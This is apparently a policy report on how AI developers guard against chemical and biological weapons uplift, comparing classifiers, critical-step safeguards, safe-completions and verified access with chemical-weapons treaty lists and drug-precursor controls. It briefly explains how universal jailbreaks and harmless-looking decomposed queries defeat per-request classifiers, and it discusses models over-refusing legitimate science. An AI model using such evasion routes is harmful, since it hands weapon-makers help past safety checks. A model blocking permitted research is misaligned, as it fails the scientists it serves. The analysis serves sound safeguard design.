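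Anthropic's second reply was that its classifiers tried to block all uses of concern, including those that needed only brief guidance. This reduces the risk, but it goes beyond the narrow policy. A developer that blocks a single answer because it alone could help a weapon-maker is restricting component knowledge. A supporter of the narrow policy can accept this for requests that are plainly about weapons, but it is harder to accept for a laboratory question that thousands of researchers might ask.

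### Recognising a project in time

The second assumption relies on weapons projects being long. A person who needs dozens of answers gives the developer a chance to notice the project with each question.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier has a 10% chance of catching each of a weapon-maker's requests, and that the developer acts whenever one is caught. A single request has a 90% chance of getting through, but the chance that 40 requests all get through is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A fairly weak classifier could therefore protect well against a long project.

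The calculation assumes that each request carries a separate risk of being caught. If a person finds a disguise that always works, making forty requests is no riskier than making one, so the length of the project no longer helps the developer. A universal jailbreak has this effect, which makes Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks easier to understand.

An attacker might also get help with a weapon without using a jailbreak. Anthropic considered whether someone could ask about seemingly harmless topics and use the answers in weapons work. No single request would then look like part of a weapons project. Anthropic thought this unlikely to give significant uplift, because it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through harmless-looking questions. It repeated this assessment in February 2026.

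This reply describes what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to do, but the company published no results with it showing how often they succeed against disguised projects. It also has the same problem as the reply about short exchanges. If a classifier's only evidence is a harmless-looking question, it can't block that question for someone building a weapon without blocking it for everyone.

Meta's long-term monitoring suits the narrow policy better, since a reviewer who sees weeks of requests may notice what a filter misses when it checks each one. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use slower checks on past conversations to find jailbreaks, but by February 2026 it had given this work less emphasis because the results were not actionable enough. Since June it has kept a 30-day record of traffic for its most capable models, but this record will contain only part of a project that lasts several months.

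The second assumption is also much harder to defend if the first is wrong. A beginner who needs months of help keeps sending requests, so the developer can miss the early ones and still recognise the project later. But if a handful of answers is enough, the developer has to recognise the project from a few requests that don't yet show much of a pattern.

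## The case for guarding critical steps and checking who is asking

A developer has options between withholding most of a subject and waiting until it can recognise a whole weapons project. It can guard only the steps that weapon-makers find hardest, explain a subject to everyone but hold back the working detail, or find out who is asking and give some users more than others. AI companies already use versions of all three, often in the same product.

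### Guarding the hardest steps

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June and covers the models behind the Grok chatbot. xAI worries that a model could compile scattered knowledge and so get someone quickly past the bottlenecks in weapons development. It therefore tries to identify the critical steps in its main risk scenarios and to slow a malicious user's progress through them with several layers of safeguards. It trains Grok to decline harmful requests, gives it standing instructions that enforce the refusal policy, and runs classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

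A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows the appeal of guarding critical steps. Suppose a weapons project has ten stages and fails if any one of them fails. A group has a 95% chance of passing each of nine stages but only a 5% chance of passing the tenth, so its overall chance is about 3%. A model that made the nine easy stages certain would raise that to 5%, while a model that only raised the hard stage to 50% would raise it to about 32%. By guarding the hard stage, a developer could prevent most of the added danger and still let the model answer questions about the other nine.

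The developer has to know which stage is hard, though, and that depends on the group's expertise. A stage that beginners can't complete may be routine for a trained specialist, so a list of bottlenecks based on beginners could miss the few problems an expert team wants help with. The list also goes out of date as models and laboratory tools improve. xAI plans a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model or after a serious incident.

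A more basic objection is that critical steps are often hard for honest researchers too. A chemist whose purification keeps failing wants help because the step is difficult. Guarding only critical steps leaves far more of chemistry and biology open than Anthropic's launch rule for Fable 5 did, but it may remove the help that working scientists value most.

xAI's own wording leaves it unclear how Grok should treat that chemist. The company says its most basic safeguard is to have public models decline requests showing "clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity". Vaccine research is a dual-use activity, so a literal reading would rule out a great deal of ordinary science. Elsewhere xAI reserves its heightened safeguards for prompts that show an intent to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, which would let the chemist through. A rule about critical steps would cover the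 step whatever the user seemed to intend.

### Checking a secret list

xAI describes this approach without naming the steps it guards. That is sensible, since a public list of the places where weapons projects usually fail would tell a weapon-maker where to concentrate. But it leaves outsiders unable to see whether the company has overlooked an important step, or has listed so many that it is really restricting the whole subject.

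A government body could read the list in confidence and publish only its judgement. AI companies already work with such bodies. OpenAI, for example, says it works closely on biology with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which both test advanced models. The check would be more informative if the government's experts wrote their own list before seeing the company's. They could then report that the company had covered, say, 17 of their 20 steps, without identifying any of them. If two panels of experts produced very different lists, that would cast doubt on the whole approach.

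Testers could also ignore the list and question the model about steps they consider critical. A detailed answer would reveal a gap, but not whether xAI left the step off the list or listed it and failed to guard it. Testers would need a second set of questions, about ordinary research, to check whether the safeguards block too much. xAI says it may use public and internal benchmarks to measure how well its models resist helping with such weapons. A good score would be reassuring only about the questions in the benchmark, and those may not cover the critical steps.

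### Explaining without instructing

OpenAI's 2025 policy for biology gives the public explanations but not laboratory instructions. It relies on the fact that experts can often turn a general explanation into laboratory work, while beginners usually can't. An explanation can therefore help a professional, who very probably has a legitimate reason to ask, and still be nearly useless to an amateur who wants a weapon.

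This works against beginners, and OpenAI wrote the policy for models that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. But a malicious expert can fill in the gaps as easily as an honest one, so the policy offers much less protection against the skilled teams that became a concern for Anthropic a year later.

It also fails honest experts who need the detail. General advice about why experiments go wrong is little help to someone trying to fix a particular one. OpenAI concedes on its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

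With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that teaches a model to give these partial answers. OpenAI developed it because refusal training had made its models too sensitive to phrasing. The older o3 model answered the fireworks question in full technical detail but refused a version that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

For the first of two training stages, OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant safety policy and records the model's reasoning and answer. It discards unsafe examples and trains the new model on the rest, with the policy text removed from the requests. The new model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give general guidance when a subject is restricted, and to decline with a reason and some alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

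In the second stage the model produces its own answers, and two automated graders score each one between 0 and 1. One score, *s*, is for safety and the other, *h*, is for helpfulness. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose, with invented scores, that a detailed answer to a dual-use question gets 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A flat refusal gets 1.0 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is also 0.1. A general explanation that gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety has a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards answers like it.

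OpenAI also rewrote the policy on illegal activity that the graders apply. They now judge whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not a method to follow. Purpose still matters if the user reveals it. If someone announces a plan to hurt people, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give anyone else.

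### How well the method worked

OpenAI made two comparisons. The first was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. Both are real products, but they differ in much more than their safety training. The second was between two experimental models that OpenAI built the same way, except that one was trained with refusals and the other with safe-completions. The second comparison is better evidence about the method itself.

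OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each with every model, and had another model grade them. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The safe-completion model's safe answers were also more helpful. The new method produced slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though OpenAI thought the extra failures were probably less severe.

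OpenAI also tested the models on 620 requests related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the experimental pair, however, safe-completions only matched refusal training on safety, while raising helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. The method seems to make biology answers more useful with no measured loss of safety, but much of GPT-5's large safety gain in biology may come from other differences between GPT-5 and o3.

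On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. A half-point gain may not help a scientist much, because a model can raise its average by replacing refusals with safety advice that would not help fix a failing experiment.

Human reviewers largely agreed with the automated graders. OpenAI gave them answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour without saying which model wrote each one. In the experimental pair of models, they judged 90% of safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer in 30%; the rest were ties. OpenAI had chosen these reviewers for their record on office-type knowledge work, so they may have missed technical details that would matter to a weapon-maker.

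Both the graders and the reviewers judged answers to single requests. A persistent user might combine many general answers into something more specific, even if each answer received a high safety score.

### Deciding by user

Limits on detail are frustrating mainly because they apply to everyone. Governments license the buyers of some chemicals, and a developer could similarly give sensitive answers only to people it has checked. Wybitul sets out how such a system might work.

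Experts would first break a dangerous activity into its components and estimate how often each is used for harmless and harmful ends. They would use these estimates to sort the components into categories, each with its own form of verification. When the model began an answer in a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials and either release the answer or explain which check the user still had to pass. For borderline cases, the developer could log the exchange more closely and review the answer before sending it. Wybitul is encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already divides a dangerous activity into parts by listing precursors as well as finished weapons.

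This restricts component knowledge, but users can get past the restriction by proving who they are. Wybitul's best argument for it is that a developer could offer verification for requests it would otherwise refuse and change nothing else. Users who pass the check would then get an answer, and those who dislike it would be no worse off than before. This need not reduce safety, provided the check is strict enough to keep out nearly all malicious users.

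Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who had no problem before. Wybitul argues that the inconvenience would be small even under a crude rule. Requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries to Claude, and an identity check costs less than two dollars per person. But most of those queries would presumably come from people who study or work in biology, so some of them would face the check constantly, even though most users would never see it.

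Some dangerous knowledge may also be hard to divide this way. Wybitul accepts that every component of a harmful activity could be essential to harmless work, which would leave no obvious component to put behind the strictest check.

### The programmes now running

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives participants access to biology capabilities that the company withholds from the public in Fable. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. When Fable 5.1 launched, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and for selected US organisations. Anthropic has since opened it to applications.

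Verified researchers get Mythos itself, not Fable with its fallback, but they do not escape monitoring. Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic covers them too.

One of OpenAI's two main access routes is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form through which vetted organisations can use the company's general models for biology. The approved uses include drug and vaccine development, public-health work, regulatory work and "institutionally supervised scientific education". An applicant has to prove its identity and affiliation and show that its research fits its institution's mission. It must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees the access. It has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access at any time.

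The other route gives access to a specialised model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for qualified business customers in the United States, and a September update extended it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI looks for research with a clear public benefit, good oversight, and secure systems that only approved staff can use. In one test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had the model predict how unpublished RNA sequences would function, and the best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

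OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists medicinal chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting among the model's uses. OpenAI's 2025 policy withholds troubleshooting from the general public, so the company is combining two of the compromises by giving everyone the explanation and letting approved users get the working detail as well. Buying a subscription does not give access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers the cost for selected government partners and vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

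xAI leaves itself room to do something similar. It says it may offer the full functions of its models only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and may give businesses features that it withholds from people using its mobile apps.

### Three applicants

Tiered access suits a toxicologist at a large drug company well. The employer can apply, its research fits the approved uses, and it probably has a security department that can supervise the account. A colleague who leaves to start a two-person consultancy has the same knowledge and need, but may struggle to show separate controls against misuse by staff.

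Even the employed toxicologist might lack the right certificate under Wybitul's scheme. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle dangerous pathogens, and someone who works with toxic chemicals may never have needed one. Wybitul expects experts in each field to choose suitable credentials, so chemistry would need its own. OpenAI's form also asks for a biology research purpose, which is easy to show for someone developing a new medicine but harder for an industrial chemist who wants to know whether a solvent is dangerous to workers.

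An undergraduate revising alone for a pharmacology exam has no organisation to apply for access on their behalf. A university could seek access for a supervised course, a use OpenAI accepts, but this would not cover questions from a personal account. A principal investigator might be able to add a student instead. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan that lets the verified head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution add the lab's researchers. The plan is separate from the verification programme, but the same arrangement could work there.

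The student may not need to pass a check for most exam questions, since safe-completions should allow general explanations. If a developer did require a check for such explanations, Wybitul's identity check would be a minor nuisance for most students, but a requirement for institutional approval would exclude many of them.

The independent chemist fares worst. Suppose this person tests local water supplies for contamination in a country with few recognised institutions. OpenAI offers access worldwide but requires a verifiable affiliation, which excludes anyone without an eligible organisation. A passport might satisfy an identity check, but the higher categories would still require a certificate that the country may not issue. The chemist may also have no specialist colleagues to ask, so a refusal could do them more harm than it would do the toxicologist.

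Wybitul recognises the problem and suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. A reviewer could begin by allowing a narrow set of answers and logging their use closely, but would still have to judge unfamiliar documents from someone whose work nobody at the company knows. The company earns very little from one such customer and would be blamed for a bad decision, so it has a reason to refuse.

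### Trusted people can still do harm

A credential shows who someone is, where they work or what training they have, but not what they intend. The toxicologist at the drug company could pass every check and still be planning to poison someone, and an outsider could misuse an honest employee's account. OpenAI's terms address both problems, but they depend heavily on the customer noticing that something is wrong and reporting it.

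The usual reply is that malicious users are rarer among verified professionals than among the public. That is plausible, and a traceable identity should deter some of the malicious users who remain. But verified users also get better answers and have the skill to use them. In the earlier invented example, one sender in ten million is building a weapon, and each answer carries a risk of one in ten billion. If verification makes malicious users ten times rarer, but an unrestricted answer has a one-in-ten chance of saving an expert's failing project, the risk per answer rises to one in a billion.

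The higher risk may be worth accepting, because a verified scientist can also do much more good with the answer. But it means a developer should watch verified users at least as carefully as everyone else, and many of those users will object. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and a drug company has commercial reasons to keep its research plans off other companies' servers.

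In September, Anthropic said eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until it could offer them storage under their own control. This concession is fairly safe because Fable keeps its biology restrictions. If a developer offered an unrestricted model on the same terms, it would have no past conversations to review. It would have to rely on live filters and the customer's own supervisors to catch a trusted scientist working on a weapon.

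## How chemical weapons law uses lists and purposes

The diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, mostly during the 1980s, had to ban weapons made from chemicals that ordinary factories also use. They defined the ban by purpose rather than by a list of chemicals, then added lists to show inspectors where to look. Since the treaty took effect in 1997, experts have worried that officials focus on the lists at the expense of the ban itself.

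### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, which Article II defines to include toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this ...". To qualify for this exception, the types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose.

The treaty defines toxic chemicals and precursors very broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic chemical. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

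Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, because it covers chemicals in general and uses their purpose to decide whether they are weapons. The Trench's 2018 blog post *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that the rule prohibits by default, so every toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted use.

The condition about quantities helps inspectors judge intentions, which are hard to see. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this condition the principle of consistency. If a laboratory says it holds a nerve agent to test protective masks, a few grams would fit that explanation, but a tonne would not. An inspector can measure the amount without trusting the laboratory's account of its plans.

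Because the definition names no chemicals, it also covers those not yet invented. Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* quotes a 2003 report in which the OPCW's scientific advisers defended this breadth. They wrote that without it, the treaty would not cover new or undisclosed warfare agents.

### What the Schedules are for

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the treaty's three lists, called Schedules, and states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Schedules identify the chemicals that governments must report and inspectors may check. Some entries name one chemical, while others describe a family with related structures. The Stimson Center's *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (2021) explains that a family entry can cover a large group of chemicals without naming each one.

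Governments assign a chemical to a Schedule by weighing its danger against its ordinary uses. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use. For this Schedule, governments also consider whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, and whether it closely resembles a chemical already listed there or is a precursor for the final step in making one. Schedule 2 covers chemicals, including important precursors, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers former weapons and other risky chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. Two equally poisonous chemicals can end up on different Schedules because one has a much bigger market.

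The duties are lighter for chemicals with more commercial use. The UK government's business guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) gives the rules for routine inspections.

| Chemicals | Annual amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any, at a declared production site | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
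| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies must report smaller amounts than these. The reporting threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to UK government (2025) guidance. For Schedule 3 chemicals it is 30 tonnes, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Trade rules also vary by schedule. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that member states may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with one another. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if it certifies the end use and promises not to pass them on.

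The last row of the table covers plants that make no listed chemical. Inspectors visit these plants because the equipment there is versatile enough to make toxic chemicals or precursors, so even routine checks do not rely entirely on the Schedules.

Very little of this is a ban. Schedule 1 comes closest, since the treaty allows its chemicals to be made only in small amounts under strict supervision. A company can lawfully make thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical if it has a peaceful purpose, reports what it makes and lets inspectors in.

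### Why chlorine is not on the list

German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* treats this attack as the beginning of modern chemical warfare, yet chlorine is not on any of the three Schedules.

The Trench gives two reasons why chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules. The negotiators did not think anyone would choose it as a weapon again, and industry makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspection system to follow. As a former weapon with a huge market, chlorine seems to fit the criteria for Schedule 3 quite well. But governments only have to consider those criteria, so they could leave it out. Its absence reflects the limits of inspection and is not evidence that chlorine is safe.

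A law that banned only listed chemicals would therefore have missed chlorine, the first major chemical weapon of the First World War. Under the general purpose criterion, a water company's cylinder of chlorine is lawful, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. The Trench post dates from the OPCW's investigation of an April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, when people kept asking whether chlorine was a chemical weapon at all.

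The purpose rule makes such an attack illegal, but it does little to help detect one in advance. Routine inspectors do not count chlorine cylinders. The OPCW instead expects each government to decide what extra controls, such as secure storage or reporting rules, it needs for unlisted chemicals.

### Export lists and catch-all rules

Governments began controlling trade in precursors before the treaty existed. In early 1984, a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had obtained at least some of the precursors and materials through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. Several countries responded with export controls, but the rules differed between countries and buyers soon tried to evade them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the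 European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, participation is voluntary, and each country decides how to apply the controls.

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) for precursors has 91 entries. It marks 25 of them as absent from the treaty's Schedules and gives no Schedule for another 26. Exporters therefore face a wider list than inspectors do. A wider list is easier to justify for exports because a licence application involves checking one sale, while an inspection involves sending a team to a factory.

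The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out how officials should judge an export licence application. Officials consider whether the stated use is appropriate, whether another government has refused the same buyer, the role of any middlemen, and whether the buyer can store the goods securely. They refuse the licence if they conclude that the buyer intends the goods for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that the risk of diversion is significant. Officials therefore examine a sale because the goods are on a list, then allow or refuse it based on their judgement about its purpose.

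Unlisted goods come under "catch-all" rules, which can take effect in two ways. If a dealer learns that a buyer wants an unlisted chemical for a weapon, the dealer has to tell the authorities, who decide whether the sale needs a licence. The government may also use its own intelligence about a buyer to warn the dealer that the goods may be meant for weapons, and the dealer then needs permission to export them.

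Both routes require somebody to know or suspect the purpose, so a dealer can ship the goods if neither the dealer nor the government has heard anything suspicious. Coordination between members is also weaker under catch-all rules. When one member refuses to license a listed chemical, another member has to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. That duty does not apply to catch-all refusals, though the group encourages members to share information about them.

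Under the guidelines, a seller also should not be able to get around the controls by supplying a complete plant of any size designed to make a chemical or biological weapon or a listed precursor.

### Purposes are hard to inspect

The case for lists is largely practical. The general purpose criterion requires officials to work out what someone intends to do with a chemical, and most of them have no good way to find out. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022), a former OPCW policy officer, asks how anyone enforcing the treaty can tell whether a chemical is listed or whether someone means to use it as a weapon. Intent is much harder to determine, but Kelle observes that an official who is not a chemist may be unable even to check the list, because many entries describe molecular structures.

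The treaty lets any member that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, listed or not, with only 12 hours' notice. But according to the UK government guide, no country had ever asked for one. By contrast, inspectors had visited Schedule 2 sites in the UK every three or four years on average. Kelle doubts that a challenge inspection over the recent nerve-agent poisonings would do more than worsen relations between governments.

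Otherwise, the purpose rule depends mainly on national law. A US Department of Justice brief quotes the American statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly make or possess a chemical weapon and defines the weapon by purpose, much as the treaty does. Many countries were slow to do the same. Five years after the treaty took effect, only about 46% of member states had told the OPCW about their criminal laws, according to Pearson (2002), *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a workshop of officials and outside experts.

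In 2003, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that some unlisted chemicals will be dangerous if misused, wherever governments draw the line between listed and unlisted ones. They accepted some risk as unavoidable if inspections were to remain acceptable, feasible and affordable.

Even Pearson, a leading advocate of the purpose rule, favours something like a list. In the later of the two papers, Pearson suggests that governments enforce the rule with data from chemical-safety programmes, which record how toxic a substance is and how much of it industry makes. Officials could then concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals available in quantity. This would be a longer and more flexible list than the Schedules, but officials would also use it to decide where to look first.

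### When the list becomes the law

Officials can easily come to treat the Schedules as the whole of the law, because listed chemicals require forms, deadlines and inspections, while unlisted ones usually require no work until someone suspects a crime.

Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons scholar quoted by Pearson, saw this happening by 2000. He told a British parliamentary committee that OPCW staff were "sighted only towards" the 29 chemicals and 14 families then on the Schedules. This left national authorities mainly responsible for the purpose rule, which he considered vital to the treaty's future.

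The 2002 workshop report describes a similar "unfortunate trend" towards narrowing the treaty's scope. It recommends that inspectors at plants making unlisted chemicals spend less effort confirming that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and more checking whether the products fit the plant's declared purposes. The general purpose criterion already covered certain nerve agents missing from the Schedules, so the report rejects the claim that their absence left a "gap" in the treaty. States first added some of these agents to Schedule 1 in 2020.

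Governments can also use the lists selectively. The Trench argues that Russia tends to emphasise the Schedules over the purpose rule, and that this shapes its position on chlorine.

Much of the evidence for this drift is expert opinion, and much of it comes from the treaty's first years, when the OPCW was understandably busy with existing stockpiles. Governments have also reaffirmed the broad ban in principle, notably at their 2003 review conference. But in 2022 Kelle was still urging governments to reaffirm and clarify the purpose rule.

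### What this suggests for AI safeguards

A developer that wants to restrict component knowledge can cite the Schedules as a precedent, because they apply to a chemical regardless of who holds it. But the precedent supports lighter controls than Fable 5 had at launch. The treaty nearly bans a chemical only when it has little or no legitimate use. Toxicology and virology have many legitimate users, so a developer following the same logic would keep answering questions on these subjects, while recording most of them and reviewing the worrying ones. A defender of broader restrictions can reply that a developer cannot take back an answer, whereas an inspector can return to a factory and measure what is left.

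What the treaty prohibits is much closer to the narrow policy of stopping only weapons projects, since it allows precursors held for a peaceful use. The export rule about complete plants is also a fair parallel to refusing end-to-end assistance. But governments never relied on purpose alone, and the catch-all rules show why, since they work only when someone knows or suspects what the buyer intends. Few weapon-makers will tell a chatbot what they intend, so a developer with a narrow refusal policy would probably still need a list of sensitive subjects to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

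Guarding critical steps and checking users most closely matches how the law works. The first two Schedules give special attention to precursors used in the final stage of production, and export officials ask who is buying and why, much as developers do in a tiered-access programme. Developers could also borrow the principle of consistency, checking whether a request fits its stated purpose. Revising for an exam is a good reason to ask how a poison works, but it does not explain a request for detailed laboratory procedure.

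Governments publish their lists, so companies know their duties and critics can argue about omissions. If a developer's staff began to treat a private list like xAI's as complete, few outsiders would notice. A list borrowed from public law can also leave gaps. Anthropic's example of a classifier rule based on Schedule 1 would not cover chlorine if used alone. A developer that uses any list also needs its own catch-all, such as OpenAI's rule for users who announce a plan to hurt people.

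## Whether precursor controls have reduced supply and harm

Chemical attacks are too rare to show whether the treaty's lists prevent them. Illegal drugs offer a much better test. The United States has controlled the chemicals used to make drugs since 1989, and police and hospitals regularly record prices, seizures and admissions, so researchers can compare the months before and after a new rule. Drug-makers differ from weapon-makers in many ways, but both need materials that also have legal uses.

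Research on drug precursors uses the word loosely. It includes chemicals that help to process a drug without becoming part of it.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

The most dramatic success came in mid-1995, when the US government cut the supply of chemicals for making methamphetamine, a powerful stimulant. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions and felony arrests for methamphetamine both fell by half, treatment admissions fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

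The shortage was temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests approached their earlier levels within eighteen. But a temporary disruption can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily to their earlier level over eighteen months, the disruption would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

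Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, explain that these chemicals made a good target because few companies produce them. Most ingredients of methamphetamine are widely available, but the critical ones require a complex, large-scale industrial process. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, only four countries had factories that made one of the main inputs. According to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) took advantage of this by asking foreign governments to cut off supplies to traffickers and by shutting down American "rogue" companies that knowingly sold traffickers large quantities.

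Officials could therefore disrupt a whole market by pressuring a few suppliers. The closest equivalent in AI policy is guarding critical steps, which also focuses on the few things a project can't easily do without.

Expecting similar results from an ordinary rule would be risky. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg describe the shortage as probably one of the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug availability in any developed country in 40 years. They also note that studies of it rely mainly on changes over time, which makes its lasting effects hard to separate from other later changes in the drug market.

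### Limits on cold medicines

The same three economists studied a more typical measure. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing the critical ingredients. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought and keep the medicines out of customers' reach. Most states also required buyers to show identification, and many made shops record each sale in a logbook.

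Because the states acted at different times, the economists could compare states that already had restrictions in a given month with states that did not. They also adjusted for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes and each state's own trend. Police had begun finding fewer methamphetamine laboratories in early 2004, before most of the laws took effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated their effect.

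The restrictions reduced the number of laboratories by an estimated 36% and production capacity by about 26%. Capacity fell less because the clearest effects were on smaller laboratories. The true reductions may have been slightly larger, because police sometimes visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logbooks and so may have found a larger share of the remaining laboratories.

Drug use did not measurably change. The share of workers testing positive stayed almost the same, and the estimate was precise enough that a change of more than about a tenth is unlikely. Hospital tests also showed no significant change, but that estimate was less precise. The economists found no evidence of higher prices or fewer drug arrests either, and concluded that users probably got the drug from elsewhere. The DEA had estimated that US laboratories other than the largest supplied only 35% of the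 methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and imports from Mexico increased around the time of the new laws.

Having fewer laboratories was still a benefit, since they produce toxic waste. But the states' controls also placed some burden on people with colds, and they did not reduce use of the drug.

Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, estimated what would have happened without the law by building a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other states that closely matched Mississippi's earlier record of laboratory seizures. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in the real state, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic one. When the researchers repeated the exercise for every other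 state in their comparison group, as if each had passed the law, none showed as large an effect. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi, but their price data were noisy and they had no usable data on drug use.

Official assessments at the time relied heavily on laboratory counts. The DEA testified in 2005 that laboratory seizures had fallen by 51% in Oklahoma over a year, and by about 42% in Oregon in the four months after a new rule. Later research makes both figures weaker evidence of success. In Oklahoma, the share of emergency-department urine tests that were positive for methamphetamine rose by 14–19% after the restrictions. In Oregon, a study that accounted for the existing trend found no effect from the 2004 rule, only from a stricter one the next year.

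An AI developer could make the same mistake by judging a safeguard by how many requests it blocks. Refusals, like laboratory seizures, are easy to count, but the count does not show whether anyone failed to get what they wanted.

### Fourteen successes and twenty-three failures

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, is the fullest account of the evidence. The reviewers searched 13 databases and found 26 studies that met their standards. These studies covered 37 interventions, mostly new laws, of which the reviewers judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective.

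The results depended partly on where in the supply chain a government acted. Five of the ten measures aimed at wholesale trade were effective, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at shops. The other two interventions closed companies that had been diverting chemicals to drug-makers, and both were effective.

Some of the best-known results show how widely the effects varied:

| Intervention | Main reported changes | Duration |
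|---|---|---|
| 1989 US wholesale law, heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 US wholesale law, cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
| 2006 US rule on a cocaine-processing chemical | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery when data ended after 5–8 years |
| 2007 closure of a Mexican company | Treatment admissions down 56% in Mexico, past-year use down 35% in the US | Admissions: until 2008. Use: partial recovery by 2013 |
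| 2008 Mexican precursor ban | Treatment admissions down 15% in Mexico, no effect found in the US | Until data ended in 2009 |
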